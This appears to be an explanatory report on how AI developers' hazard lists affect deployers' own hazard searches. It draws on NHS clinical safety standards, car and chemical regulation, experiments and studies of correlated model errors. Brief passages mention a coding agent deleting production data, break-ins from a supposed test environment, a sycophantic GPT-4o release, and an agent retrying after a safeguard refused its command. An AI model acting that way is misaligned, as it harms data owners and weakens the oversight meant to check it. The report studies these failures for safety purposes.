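| The chatbot tells a man with a tight chest to rest, and nobody reads the conversation until morning | Yes | Yes, if a nurse reads urgent conversations at night | Each can find half of it |
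| The chatbot correctly refers a patient to the nurse line, which has closed | No | Yes | The hospital |
| A patient confuses two clinics with nearly the same name | No, unless the model knows to warn her | Yes | The hospital |

The tight chest is the hardest case. The developer may record that its model sometimes underestimates urgent symptoms, but assume deployers will have a nurse checking. The hospital may know that no nurse works at night, but assume the model will recognise an emergency. Each could write an accurate list and still leave out the hazard, because it comes from the model's weakness combined with the lack of a nurse. The security incidents of 2026 also arose from a combination of weaknesses. Either a properly sealed test environment or a more cautious model would have prevented the break-ins from the supposed simulation.

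AI agents make such combinations more common because they can act on whatever the deployer connects them to. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) mentions a company that separated its development and production databases only after a coding agent deleted production data, the live data a service depends on. A developer could reasonably list "may delete files" as a hazard, but it couldn't know how a particular customer had set up its databases.

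A deployer's own safeguards can also change how an agent behaves. Zhao and colleagues studied a safeguard that refuses risky commands and then lets the agent try something else. Records of 7,200 runs without the safeguard weren't enough to decide whether either of two versions of it was acceptable, because they didn't show what the agent would do after a refusal. To find out, the researchers had to restart the affected runs from saved points and watch what the agent did. A hospital that added a filter would face the same uncertainty if it relied on a developer's tests of the model alone.

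The boundary between the two kinds of hazard can shift. A developer that hears from hundreds of hospitals may learn that night-time handovers often fail, which no single hospital could establish. It could then add this problem to its list without knowing any hospital's rota. Some setting hazards are therefore missing from the list because nobody has reported them or because the developer hasn't asked.

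The distinction affects how much readers could miss by relying on a list. Suppose that 16 of the 40 hazards in the hospital example are in the model and 24 are in the setting. The developer lists 15 of the model hazards and five of the setting hazards, again 20 in total. Its list covers 94% of the model hazards but only 21% of the setting hazards. Perfect testing of the model would add only one entry, leaving 19 setting hazards unlisted.

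In the earlier version of this example, the staff were equally good at finding every hazard. More realistically, they know their hospital better than they know language models. Suppose they would find 60% of the setting hazards and 10% of the model hazards unaided. They would still find 16 hazards on average, but 11 or 12 of these would be absent from the developer's list, up from eight. If reading the list halved the number of unlisted hazards they found, as in the first example, they would lose nearly six instead of four.

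## What happened in industries where suppliers already pass hazard analyses to users?

Hospitals, carmakers and factories already receive safety analyses from suppliers who can't see how customers will use the product. The rules divide the work differently in each industry. An English hospital gets a software manufacturer's analysis and must also write its own. A carmaker gets a list of the part maker's assumptions about the car. A factory in the EU gets a description of the conditions under which it can safely use a chemical.

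### Health software in England

Two national standards, first issued in 2009, cover software that the National Health Service (NHS) uses in patient care. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy their products. The hospital's chatbot would probably fall under both.

The manufacturer assesses the product first. It defines what the product does and where people will use it, identifies the hazards, estimates the severity and likelihood of harm from each, and adds controls until the remaining risk is acceptable. It records this in a hazard log, then uses the log to argue in a clinical safety case report that the product is safe. A clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with some training in risk management, leads the work.

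DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to make its report available to the organisation receiving the product, according to Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025). NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for suppliers, says the documents must include the hazard log and be good enough for a deployer to make an informed assessment. The manufacturer's analysis may include safeguards that only the deployer can put in place, such as keeping a nurse on duty whenever patients can use the chatbot.

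A manufacturer can use one safety case for every deployer, but each deployer must then go through the same steps for its own site, with its own safety officer, hazard log and report.

NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* advises general practices to understand the manufacturer's assessment, "then re-evaluate and form their own". A practice that follows this advice will already know the hazards the manufacturer identified when it starts looking for others.

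The same advice calls the standards mandatory, but NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health organisations need only "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018. Parliament has since created a stronger duty to comply, which NHS England expects future versions to use.

### How many deployers do their own analysis

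Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom-of-information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England in early 2025 (*Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, 2025). The 178 that said how many digital products they used reported 14,747 deployments in total. A product that ten hospitals use counts as ten deployments, because each hospital should have assessed it.

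| Safety case reports on record | Share of deployments |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer's and deployer's | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% |
| Deployer's only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because not every organisation answered every question. Each share is based on 8,500 to 9,300 deployments.

Hospitals had their own hazard analysis for only about 22% of deployments. The other 78% had no recorded analysis, and nobody at the hospital seems to have looked for hazards at all. That is a more basic problem than a manufacturer's list narrowing the search.

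The two kinds of report also tend to occur together. An organisation had written its own report about two-thirds of the time when it held the manufacturer's (17.3 out of 26.0), but only about 6% of the time when it didn't (4.6 out of 74.7). These figures don't show that having the manufacturer's report leads an organisation to write its own, because a well-run hospital would probably do both, and many old systems have neither report. Still, having the manufacturer's analysis may make it much easier for a hospital to start its own, in which case withholding hazard lists from AI deployers could leave many of them with no analysis.

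Some hospitals may have done more than their records show. One organisation said that it didn't ask for manufacturers' reports when buying software, because suppliers should provide them anyway, and that it kept no record of them. Organisations also disagreed about which products the standards cover. Some hospital trusts reported three products and one reported 1,115.

Full compliance is possible, at least for smaller collections of software. Thirteen organisations had both reports for every product, and the largest had 50 products. However, Oskrochi and colleagues didn't assess the quality of the reports. They mention deployers that barely changed a template or adopted another organisation's whole safety case, but don't estimate how many.

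### Whether deployers copy the manufacturer's log

The closest evidence on copying comes from three workshops that NHS Digital, then the health service's technology body, held in 2016. The 34 participants were mostly clinicians and engineers who made, deployed or assessed health software. NHS Digital safety specialists then reviewed 20 safety case reports to check and add to what the participants said.

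Habli, White and colleagues report in *Exploring the Notion of Hazards for Health IT* that deployers commonly adapted the manufacturer's hazard log to their own setting. Deployers thought manufacturers had more competence and resources to write one. The researchers describe adopting a log without the necessary adaptation as a "potential consequence" of this practice, but do not report how often this happened. One participant did say that hazards were generic and "often lifted from other documents", and blamed this on staff doing the work at the last minute.

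*What is the Safety Case for Health IT?* (Habli, White and colleagues, 2018), a fuller account of the same workshops, adds that deployers often failed to check whether the manufacturer's hazards were relevant to them. Health organisations seldom provided enough resources for safety work, and when they did, staff typically used them to confirm that a risk was acceptable instead of assessing whether it was. This resembles Siddique's prediction that engineers who start from a finished draft will spend most of their effort checking it, though lateness and lack of money could explain the behavior here just as well.

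Many entries in hazard lists for health software were either technical faults with no stated effect on patients, such as "network unavailability", or so general that they could apply anywhere, such as "wrong prescription". Most of the 20 reports, which came from manufacturers, health organisations and NHS Digital, lacked a detailed description of the software and where staff would use it, so readers can't easily tell whether the writers had in mind a small rural clinic or a city emergency department.

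Clinicians tended to think of problems they had already experienced, while engineers were more comfortable imagining things that had never happened. Clinicians also treated some of the engineers' hazards, such as a delay in care, as everyday problems that people recover from. A hospital that relied only on its clinicians to find hazards might therefore miss some that a manufacturer's log would have included.

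These findings are ten years old, and NHS Digital chose both the participants and the reports. Several of the researchers also worked there, although they had little reason to exaggerate the faults of a scheme they helped run. The more serious limitation is that nobody compared deployers who had seen a manufacturer's log with deployers who hadn't. Some hospitals may have copied a log and still found every hazard they would have found without it.

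### A report with the answers filled in

Some manufacturers also draft the deployer's safety report. Concentric Health makes software that hospitals use to record patients' consent to treatment. Its *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template* leaves the hospital's name blank but already includes much of the analysis.

The template lists 14 hazards, such as attaching a consent form to the wrong patient's record. It rates six as moderate and eight as low, and concludes that "no further mitigation is required at this time". It also describes the hospital's safeguards as if the hospital had written them, including promises to train staff to log out and to offer patients printed information.

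Much of this would help a hospital, for example by showing which safeguards are its own responsibility. Some sections apply only to certain arrangements, such as wards where staff can't use their own phones. Concentric Health also includes a yearly review, in which a multidisciplinary team looks for new hazards, and a local log that accounts for local factors.

But the template already describes this team's work as if it had happened. A safety officer could fill in the blanks and produce a report of a careful local search that no one had made. None of the 14 hazards covers, for example, a ward that gives patients a sedative before the surgeon brings the tablet computer for them to sign on. This is one company's template, and there is no evidence that any hospital used it without doing the analysis.

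A clinical safety officer would need some confidence to reject a supplier's hazard ratings. According to Oskrochi and colleagues, these officers typically get nine to 12 hours of training, much of it online, and inexperienced ones find it harder to challenge senior managers.

### AI scribes and the review of the standards

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. In its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, NHS England tells organisations to make sure the supplier has met DCB0129 and to complete DCB0160 themselves. It names some hazards, including missing or incorrect information and delayed notes. It also points out that scribes may work less well for some accents and for people with speech disorders.

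The guidance is firmer about independence after a product is in use than before. Deployers should collect and analyse their own monitoring data separately from the manufacturer's, but the guidance has no similar instruction to look for hazards before reading the manufacturer's log. NHS England also keeps a public register of scribe suppliers with their supporting evidence, but it checks only that the evidence is complete and doesn't endorse the suppliers.

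NHS England has said it will publish more example hazard logs and safety cases for scribes during 2026 and 2027. This partly meets a request from participants in the 2016 workshops, who wanted the health service to publish anonymised hazard logs so that organisations could learn from one another. An older log for online and video consultations, in NHS Digital's *Clinical Safety documentation*, comes with a warning that its hazards are "not to be considered definitive", but a similar warning did little to help students in the car experiment.

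NHS England is reviewing the standards. It held 11 focus groups in 2025, and all of them identified gaps, including how to govern AI and how to deal with interactions between complex systems. The groups also thought the arrangements for checking compliance were too weak. A public consultation followed from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

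In the consultation, NHS England asked whether the guidance should extend to AI and how to apply the standards when many organisations use similar technology. It also asked what would help organisations comply, and the first option was "standardised templates and tools". Templates would probably increase the number of deployers with a report, but whether those deployers would search more widely for hazards depends on what the templates leave for them to fill in.

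### Car components and their assumptions

A supplier may design an electronic parking brake before any carmaker has chosen it. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context".

The supplier begins by assuming what the vehicle will require of the part and how the rest of the vehicle will behave. For example, it might assume that the car weighs no more than two tonnes, that another system reports the car's speed, and that the driver will see a warning light if the brake fails. The supplier designs the part to meet safety requirements based on these assumptions and gives the assumptions to the carmaker, usually in a safety manual.

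The carmaker, or whoever is responsible for the complete vehicle system, does its own hazard analysis. It considers how each function could go wrong in different driving situations and rates each case by severity, how often the situation arises, and how easily the driver or others could avoid the harm. A parking brake that releases by itself is a nuisance on flat ground but could kill someone on a steep street. The supplier can't settle these ratings because they depend on the whole vehicle.

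The carmaker uses the ratings to work out what the parking brake must do and compares this with what the supplier assumed. If the car weighs 2.4 tonnes, one of the assumptions is false. The supplier can then change the part, the carmaker can change the car, or they can show that the difference doesn't affect safety.

We can't tell from the rules how carefully carmakers check the assumptions or how often they find a false one. The comparison also can't reveal an assumption that the supplier never wrote down. The anti-theft device that stranded hire cars on the Washington ferries depended on the unwritten assumption that a car moving with its engine off is being stolen. A supplier who hadn't thought of ferries would not have listed "the car will not travel on a ferry" as a condition.

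### Chemicals and their conditions of use

Under REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, a company that makes or imports at least ten tonnes of a substance a year must generally assess its safety. If the substance is hazardous, the company must also write exposure scenarios, which describe how people can use it safely. A scenario for a solvent might cover brushing it onto wood for up to four hours a day, with gloves and an extractor fan. The supplier attaches the relevant scenarios to the safety data sheet it sends customers.

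A business that uses the solvent (a "downstream user" under REACH) must compare its own practice with the scenario. The scenario covers a furniture workshop that brushes on the solvent under the stated conditions, but not one that sprays it, because spraying puts far more solvent into the air.

The workshop can then ask the supplier to assess spraying, go back to brushing, or find another product or supplier. Otherwise it generally has to write its own chemical safety report, although there are exemptions, including one for businesses that use less than a tonne of the substance a year. REACH also requires the workshop to tell the supplier if it has information suggesting that the recommended gloves don't protect people.

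Under REACH, a workshop whose use matches the scenario doesn't have to write its own safety report. It could meet every condition on the sheet and still have an extractor that blows the vapour towards the open window of a nursery next door. Workplace safety law separately requires employers to assess the risks of hazardous chemicals to their staff, so REACH isn't their only reason to look further. As with the car standard, the legal duty to compare their use with the scenario doesn't show how well businesses do it.

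### Passing on conclusions or assumptions

A supplier can present the same knowledge either as a conclusion or as an assumption for the user to check. Here are three ways the chatbot's supplier could describe one hazard to the hospital.

| What the supplier writes | What the hospital has to do |
|---|---|
| "Late response to urgent symptoms: moderate risk, acceptable" | Agree or disagree |
| "We assume a nurse reads every urgent message within 15 minutes" | Find out who is on duty at three in the morning |
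| "Safe for adults with non-urgent questions while a nurse is on duty" | Compare this with who uses the chatbot, and when |

The first entry probably depends on the same assumption as the second, because a supplier could hardly call the risk acceptable without assuming that somebody reads the messages. But the hospital can't see that assumption in the rating, so it has no particular reason to check the rota.

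In English health software, manufacturers pass on both conclusions and assumptions. The hazard ratings are conclusions, and the safeguards left to the deployer are close to assumptions. Car suppliers mainly pass on assumptions. An exposure scenario combines the two, because the supplier concludes that a use is safe on the assumption that certain conditions hold.

A list of assumptions should leave more room for the user's own search, since checking them requires examining the place where people will use the product. Someone who goes to look at the night rota may also notice that the nurses' phone has no signal in the basement. Bierstaker and colleagues found that auditors who had a flowchart did better with a blank table than with one the client had completed. This gives the idea some indirect support, but they didn't test a list of assumptions.

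A list of assumptions can still narrow the search for hazards. Hospital staff could check all 20 of the supplier's assumptions and consider the job finished, just as they could with 20 hazards. A supplier could also protect itself by assuming something unrealistic, such as that patients will confirm every answer with a doctor. The hospital would then have to admit that the assumption is false or tick it anyway.

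The carmaker has an opportunity to find unlisted hazards mostly because it must analyse the whole vehicle itself, and it can then compare the supplier's assumptions with its results. DCB0160 also requires the deployer to do an analysis, but participants at the 2016 workshops described deployers starting from the manufacturer's log. REACH gives users the least opportunity, because a user whose use matches the scenario usually has no further duty to assess the chemical under that law. This ranking comes from reading the rules. An experiment could test it by giving some hospital teams a supplier's hazard ratings and others the assumptions behind them, then counting the unlisted hazards each team found.

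### What is different about AI models

A solvent's chemistry stays the same from week to week, and so does a parking brake once the carmaker has fitted it, unless someone installs new software. But a developer can change a model it hosts at any time, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o. An assumption the hospital has already checked, such as that the model always refers chest pain to a nurse, may then stop being true.

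Rechecking the hazard analysis after every model update could take more time than deployers have. The typical NHS hospital trust in the survey by Oskrochi and colleagues had 49 digital products. If each ran on a model that changed four times a year, the trust would have 196 changes a year to review, or nearly four a week. Oskrochi and colleagues also mention safety cases that nobody updated after a system changed. A developer could reduce the work by stating which assumptions each update affects, so the hospital wouldn't have to repeat the whole analysis.

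General-purpose models also have far more uses than a car part or a solvent. The supplier of a parking brake can state a maximum vehicle weight, and the carmaker can weigh the car. A model's developer can state some equally clear limits, such as which languages it tested, but it can't write an exposure scenario for every use customers think of.

An AI tool's uses can also change without anyone deciding to change them. The furniture workshop has to buy a spray gun before it can start spraying, which gives it a reason to reread the data sheet. NHS England warns that a doctor can take an AI scribe beyond its intended purpose just by giving it an instruction, perhaps without meaning to. A doctor who asks the scribe to shorten a note might next ask whether the consultation missed anything. The answer could amount to medical advice, a use for which the hospital never assessed the scribe.

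## How can deployers keep their own hazard identification independent?

A deployer can keep its search independent by writing its own list of hazards before it reads the developer's, then merging the two. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 hazards are relevant to the hospital's chatbot and the developer has listed 50 of them. If staff read that list first and then find 40% of the other 50, they add 20 hazards, for a total of 70. If they search first and find 50% of the hazards the developer missed, they add 25, for a total of 75.

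The five extra hazards come entirely from the assumed gap between 40% and 50%. When medical students wrote down possible diagnoses, the gap was only three percentage points, which would mean one or two extra hazards here.

The best argument for reading the list first is that staff don't waste time rediscovering what the developer already knows. Suppose staff who search unaided spend half their day on hazards that turn out to be on the list. If they had read it first, they could have spent the whole day on the gaps. If each half-day turns up half the remaining unlisted hazards, a full day finds 75% of them, and the joint total is about 88. The list may also show where the developer didn't look. Thirty entries about the model's answers and none about nurses would be a fairly strong hint that the developer hadn't looked at nurses. In that case *pU* is higher than *p*, and reading first is better.

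The experiments show little sign of this time saving. Programmers who started from a finished review took as long as those who didn't, and students with a list took longer than those without one. But nobody told either group to set the listed items aside and look only for what was missing, so the experiments weren't a fair test of the argument.

The hospital can also search both before and after reading the list, focusing the second search on areas the list seems to cover poorly. The second search would require another meeting, but if it found five of the 25 hazards still missing, the combined total would rise from 75 to 80.

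### Four ways to divide the work

Siddique compares four ways for safety engineers to work with an AI system that can write hazard analyses:

- In serial review, engineers read the AI's analysis first, then correct it and add to it.
- In independent analysis, engineers and the AI work separately, and a lead analyst merges the results.
- In tool support, engineers do all the reasoning, and the AI only formats documents, fills in templates and checks references to standards.
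- In human-first work, engineers write their own analysis, then ask the AI what they missed.

A developer's list could take the place of the AI's analysis in every arrangement except tool support.

Siddique derives a formula for the share of hazards found in each case. Let *h* be the share one engineer finds alone and *a* the share the AI finds. For serial review with one engineer, the formula is

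*a* + (1 − *a*) × *s* × *h*,

where *s* is the fraction of the engineer's ability that survives the four effects in the theory (scope framing, attention, self-doubt and time pressure). For human-first work it is

*h* + (1 − *h*) × *r* × *a*,

where *r* is the fraction of the AI's possible contribution that reaches the final analysis. Siddique sets *r* at 0.49, assuming that the AI loses 30% of its ability by seeing the engineers' work first and that they reject 30% of its suggestions.

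For independent analysis with *k* engineers, the formula is

1 − 0.12 − 0.7 × (1 − *h*)ᵏ × (1 − *a*).

The 0.12 represents blind spots that everyone shares, including the AI. For tool support, the result is *h* less 1.5%, to allow for people occasionally handing reasoning tasks to the AI by mistake.

These results are expected values that depend on assumed numbers, although Siddique calls them bounds. The first column of figures below is from the paper, with *h* at 0.85 and *a* at 0.65. The other columns use the same formulas with different assumptions.

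| Workflow | Siddique's figures | One engineer, full time | One engineer, 40% less time | One engineer who finds only 40% alone, full time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial review | 68% | 70% | 68% | 67% |
| Independent analysis | 88% | 84% | 76% | 73% |
| Tool support | 84% | 84% | 50% | 39% |
| Human first | 90% | 90% | 67% | 59% |

The 88% figure for independent analysis assumes three engineers, while the 68% for serial review assumes one. With one engineer each, both working their full time, the gap narrows from 20 points to 14. Independent analysis then finds 84%, slightly less than the 85% the engineer supposedly finds alone, because the formula adds shared blind spots that the 85% doesn't include.

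Time matters even more. The serial figure includes a 40% cut in the engineer's time and the human-first figure includes none, although Siddique expects time pressure to affect both workflows. If managers cut both by the same amount, human-first work finds 67% of the hazards and serial review finds 68%. A hospital that requires an independent search but allows only an hour for it may gain nothing.

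The assumption that an engineer finds 85% of hazards alone is also generous. Each workshop at the London warfarin clinic found an estimated 30% to 40%. If the engineer finds 40%, serial review finds 67% of hazards, compared with 59% for human-first work. This is partly because the serial formula keeps every hazard the AI found, while the human-first formula drops many of them.

A developer writes its list before seeing the hospital's analysis, so the analysis can't influence the list. If the hospital also kept every relevant entry from that list, *r* would be 1 and the human-first figure would rise from 59% to 79%. Carefully merging the list with the hospital's own analysis could therefore matter more than doing that analysis first.

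Independent analysis outperforms serial review in all four columns, but the assumed blind spots cap it at 88%, so serial review would do better if the developer's list covered more than that. Siddique also calculates that the AI must find 74% of the hazards before serial review is at least as good as one engineer alone, but the paper's own formula gives about 84%.

### What trials of the order have found

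The randomised trial *From Tool to Teammate* tested whether clinicians do better by seeing an AI's opinion before or after forming their own. They scored 75% on diagnostic cases with conventional resources, 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they saw it second. The difference between the two orders wasn't statistically significant.

This is evidence against a large effect of order, at least on overall performance. But the scores combined everything the clinicians got right, so gains on points the AI raised could have hidden losses on points it missed. The trial also showed that people can still use advice after committing to an answer. In the second-opinion group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps improved in 36% of cases after clinicians consulted the AI.

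People don't always defer to a machine's opinion. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists read breast scans that an AI or another person had already read. When the first reading was wrong, their odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if that reading came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (81% against 85%), mainly because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen setting.

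People usually take longer when they see the AI's results later. According to *Implementation of artificial intelligence in thoracic imaging*, several studies found that radiologists read scans faster when they saw the results immediately, though they performed very slightly worse. *Who Goes First?* (2022), an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, compared showing results immediately with showing them after a provisional decision, and suggested that AI may help most when it disrupts people's thinking least. A hospital might reasonably accept a slightly worse search for hazards to save a day of nurses' time, especially if its chatbot only gives directions to the car park.

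### Recording a first pass

An independent first pass can be simple. Before opening the system card, each member of the hospital's team spends 20 minutes alone writing down hazards. The team then follows a patient's message from the first word to the last reply, adds any other hazards it finds, and saves the dated list.

The record makes it harder to drop a hazard just because the developer didn't mention it. The hospital could require a written reason for every deletion, so readers could at least see when the reason was "the developer would have listed this." The record also shows later readers which hazards staff found without help.

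Somebody has usually read the system card already, often the person who chose the chatbot. That person can answer factual questions during the first pass without suggesting hazards. In a dental surgery with eight staff, everyone may have seen the developer's hazard list. In that case, the dentist would do better to ask her receptionist what worries him than to hire an independent consultant.

Merging two lists also takes work. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes a trial in which AI replaced one of two radiologists. Cancer detection stayed about the same, but 38% more cases needed arbitration to settle a disagreement. The hospital can avoid some of this work by keeping any hazard that appears on either list until someone shows that it doesn't apply, though its register will then be longer and include some false alarms.

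### Staged disclosure

Linear sequential unmasking is a forensic procedure that controls what an examiner sees and when. The examiner records the features of the crime-scene fingerprint before seeing the suspect's. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that the examiner must then document any change to the first analysis, and that the procedure limits which changes are allowed. *Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI Laboratory adopted a more linear approach partly in response to circular reasoning in the Mayfield case, in which it had identified the wrong man.

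An expanded version of the procedure also covers information that examiners need but that could bias them. Its criteria, given in *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, are that examiners should start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. A pathologist, for example, examines the body before reading about the death.

The hospital could apply the same criteria to the developer's material.

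| When staff see it | Type of information | Example |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Urgent warnings | "This version sometimes drops the decimal point from a dose" |
| Before the search | Facts about the model | It can't see patients' records, and the developer tested it only in English and Spanish |
| After the first pass | Assumptions about its use | "A nurse reads every urgent message within 15 minutes" |
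| After checking the assumptions | Hazards, ratings and suggested safeguards | "Late response to urgent symptoms: moderate risk" |

Staff get the facts first because they may need them to think of a hazard at all, and the assumptions later because each one points to a particular way things could go wrong.

Even plain facts can steer a search. Participants in the warfarin clinic's workshops kept largely to the tasks on the diagram they were given, and hospital staff who read ten pages about the model might likewise discuss mainly the model. Staging also takes preparation, because a system card mixes facts with conclusions. Someone outside the search team has to separate them, unless the developer publishes them separately.

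A forensic procedure may not help here. A fingerprint examiner decides whether two marks match, while hospital staff have to think of hazards that nobody has pointed out to them.

### Warnings that can't wait

A developer should never withhold a warning to keep a search independent. If serious harm could happen before the search is finished, the hospital needs to know at once. The developer can warn a named safety officer who isn't on the search team and has the authority to switch off questions about medicines that morning.

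Members of the search team who treat patients also need the warning, and the record should note that they saw it. The warning makes their search slightly less independent, but without it someone might take ten times the right dose. A single warning may do little to narrow the search anyway, since in the code-review experiment by Spadini and colleagues, a comment about one bug didn't measurably stop programmers from finding other kinds.

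If patients are already using the chatbot, the hospital should act on the developer's whole list immediately and ask people who haven't read it to do the independent search.

### Different methods, people and records

A hospital can also make its search more independent by using a different method from the developer's, since teams that search the same way may miss the same hazards. If the developer sorted its list by type of harm, staff could trace a patient's message through the hospital, or use STPA to identify which decisions would be unsafe and when.

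Software security offers a partial illustration. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) compared AI agents with a rule-based scanner and found that the two detected different weaknesses. The agents were good at detecting familiar attacks, such as inserting commands into a database query, but weaker at detecting missing resource limits and repeated instances of the same fault. Snyk sells the scanner and used its findings as the reference set, so the comparison favored the scanner.

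A new method usually requires training or a facilitator, and its results can be hard to merge with the developer's list. Inviting different people to help identify hazards may be cheaper. The night receptionist, a patient who reads slowly and the technician who reconnects the phones after a power cut each know things the project team may not.

Deployers can also find hazards in incident reports, which are based on what went wrong elsewhere rather than on what the developer tested. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) describes a system that matches new AI products to 2,034 past incidents, using features such as the technology, the setting and the users. For a digital wallet that stores receipts, the system suggested an incident in which users of a chatbot service could see other people's private conversations. The wallet could expose people's data in a similar way.

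Twenty-one people used the system to revise a risk-assessment plan, and on average they rated their new plans higher on all 11 measures. The study had no control group, so an hour of thinking or a conversation with a colleague might have raised the ratings just as much. Tang and colleagues didn't count how many valid hazards participants found.

Identifying hazards from past incidents favors those that have happened before. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (Mascia, Pietrantuono et al., 2026) describes a system that generates new scenarios from pilots' and controllers' reports. The system scores a combination of causes by how many of its parts have already occurred with the same outcome. One version also requires each combination to differ somewhat from past events, but a completely unprecedented combination would still score badly,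 however dangerous it was.

Published research has a similar limit. *LITMUS* (2026) searches scientific papers for evidence that a known risk applies to a particular use of a language model. It works well for well-documented risks but poorly for others. A hospital could use it to learn a lot about biased answers, but would probably learn nothing about problems with its phone line.

Incident reports and research papers also list hazards, so staff should read them after their first pass. These sources overlap with the developer's list if the developer used them too.

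### Stating the gaps and reporting back

At the end of its analysis, the hospital should state what it didn't examine, such as patients under 16, voice messages or what happens during a power cut. Naming specific gaps shows the next reader where to start, whereas a general warning that the list may be incomplete is too vague to help. The statement takes a few minutes to write, though a manager may worry about how it would look in court.

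The hazard-analysis tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) follows principles that include disclaimers about incompleteness and disclosure of limitations. Developers could do the same with their hazard lists. A developer that wrote "we did not test conversations longer than two hours" would give deployers something specific to look into.

Deployers also need a way to report new hazards to the developer. A useful report would give the model version, the use, the conditions, and what happened or could have happened. The developer could then add the hazard to its list, or warn other deployers at once if it was serious. Colorado's repealed law would have required developers to pass on credible reports of discrimination, but developers could voluntarily set up a channel that covers other hazards too.

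Such a channel would also reduce the damage from any narrowing. In the example with 100 hazards, where the list covered half of them, the hospital and developer together missed five more hazards when the hospital read the list first. If reports from deployers raised coverage to 70%, the same ten-point drop in recall would make them miss three more. But this works only if some deployers search well enough to find hazards that aren't on the list.

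The developer would have to sort through duplicates and vague complaints, and hospitals would have to remove patients' details. A hospital might also hesitate to describe its own failings to a supplier it may later sue. Sending reports through a neutral body could help, but it would add some delay.

### An AI system as the second analyst

A hospital that can't spare a second team may be tempted to have an AI system look for hazards instead. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o to help analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 groups of people with an interest in the app, 145 losses those people might suffer and 1,159 hazards, which they merged into 50. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost under $2.

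The researchers say that without such a systematic analysis they wouldn't have anticipated many of these hazards, such as that the app might recommend trails in dangerous conditions. Other entries, such as the lack of a central dashboard, are less impressive. The researchers didn't compare the list with one written by experts, so their work shows that AI makes long lists easy to produce, but not how complete those lists are.

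Newer models seem better at describing hazards than at rating them. Wu and colleagues tested nine models on car safety and found them nearly perfect at naming who was at risk. But the best score for classifying the level of risk was 0.26 out of 1, on a measure that counts rare and common classes equally. A few simple rules, based mainly on speed and the type of road user, rated severity better than 12 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

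Asking the models to write out their reasoning first raised the share of cases they wrongly rated as needing no special safety requirements from 15% to 41%. All the cases involved one kind of malfunction, and the researchers supplied the driving situation. A hospital would need the AI to generate the situation as well. The hospital could reasonably ask an AI for possible hazards and leave the ratings to its own staff.

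A single model also misses a lot. Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, ran 24 combinations of model and software on a real program whose security flaws weren't public, and confirmed 265 flaws in total. The best combination found 60% of these over two runs, and its true coverage was probably lower, since the 265 don't include flaws that every model missed. About 38 of the flaws were found by only one model each.

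### Whether different models make different mistakes

A second model adds most when it finds what the first one misses. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 together found 43% of the errors, while one by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 57%.

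This doesn't prove that variety was the reason, because GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 alone did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. The mixed pair was also one of the better combinations among the repeated runs.

The two models tended to miss the same errors. In the main comparison, one found 56 errors and the other 64, with 35 in common, so they found 85 between them. If their findings had been independent, they would have found about 96. Estimating the total number of errors from the overlap gives 56 × 64 / 35, or about 102. Someone relying on that estimate would conclude that the models had found 83% of the errors, when they had found 57%.

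Other studies also found that different models' errors overlap. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), five models reviewing code largely detected the same bugs, and all five found nothing in 19 of 150 samples. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, as did more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

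*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that the forecasting errors of models from three developers had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. The models were GPT-4o and others of about the same age, so the exact figure is out of date.

Some of this agreement may arise because certain questions are hard for everyone. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models can succeed on the same easy items and fail on the same hard ones without depending on each other. But if both models miss a hazard because it's hard to identify, the hospital still won't learn about it from either of them.

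The developer's model is a weak choice of second analyst because it shares its training with the chatbot, and that training may have included the developer's published risk documents. If the training didn't cover a drug's withdrawal, the model probably won't list "recommends a withdrawn drug" as something the chatbot might do.

A second review by a fresh session of the same model is still better than no second review. In Song's experiment, two sessions of the original model both found, on average, 52% of the errors that either found. This overlap was 46% when the second reviewer was GPT-5.4 and 37% when it was Gemini 2.5 Flash, though Gemini's figure may be lower partly because it found few errors.

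Tests of a tool on itself look more reassuring than they are. Tetteh and colleagues ran their AI hazard-analysis tool on its own design. With strong models, it recovered 18 of 21 principles for its analysis and all eight for its governance, while with weaker models it recovered 12 and three. But the prompt already contained those principles, so the test doesn't show that a model can discover its own weaknesses. In another test that varied only the prompt, the tool mentioned the most governance hazards when the prompt contained no principles. The researchers detected these mentions by matching words and phrases, so the result is only a faint hint that a list can narrow an AI's search too.

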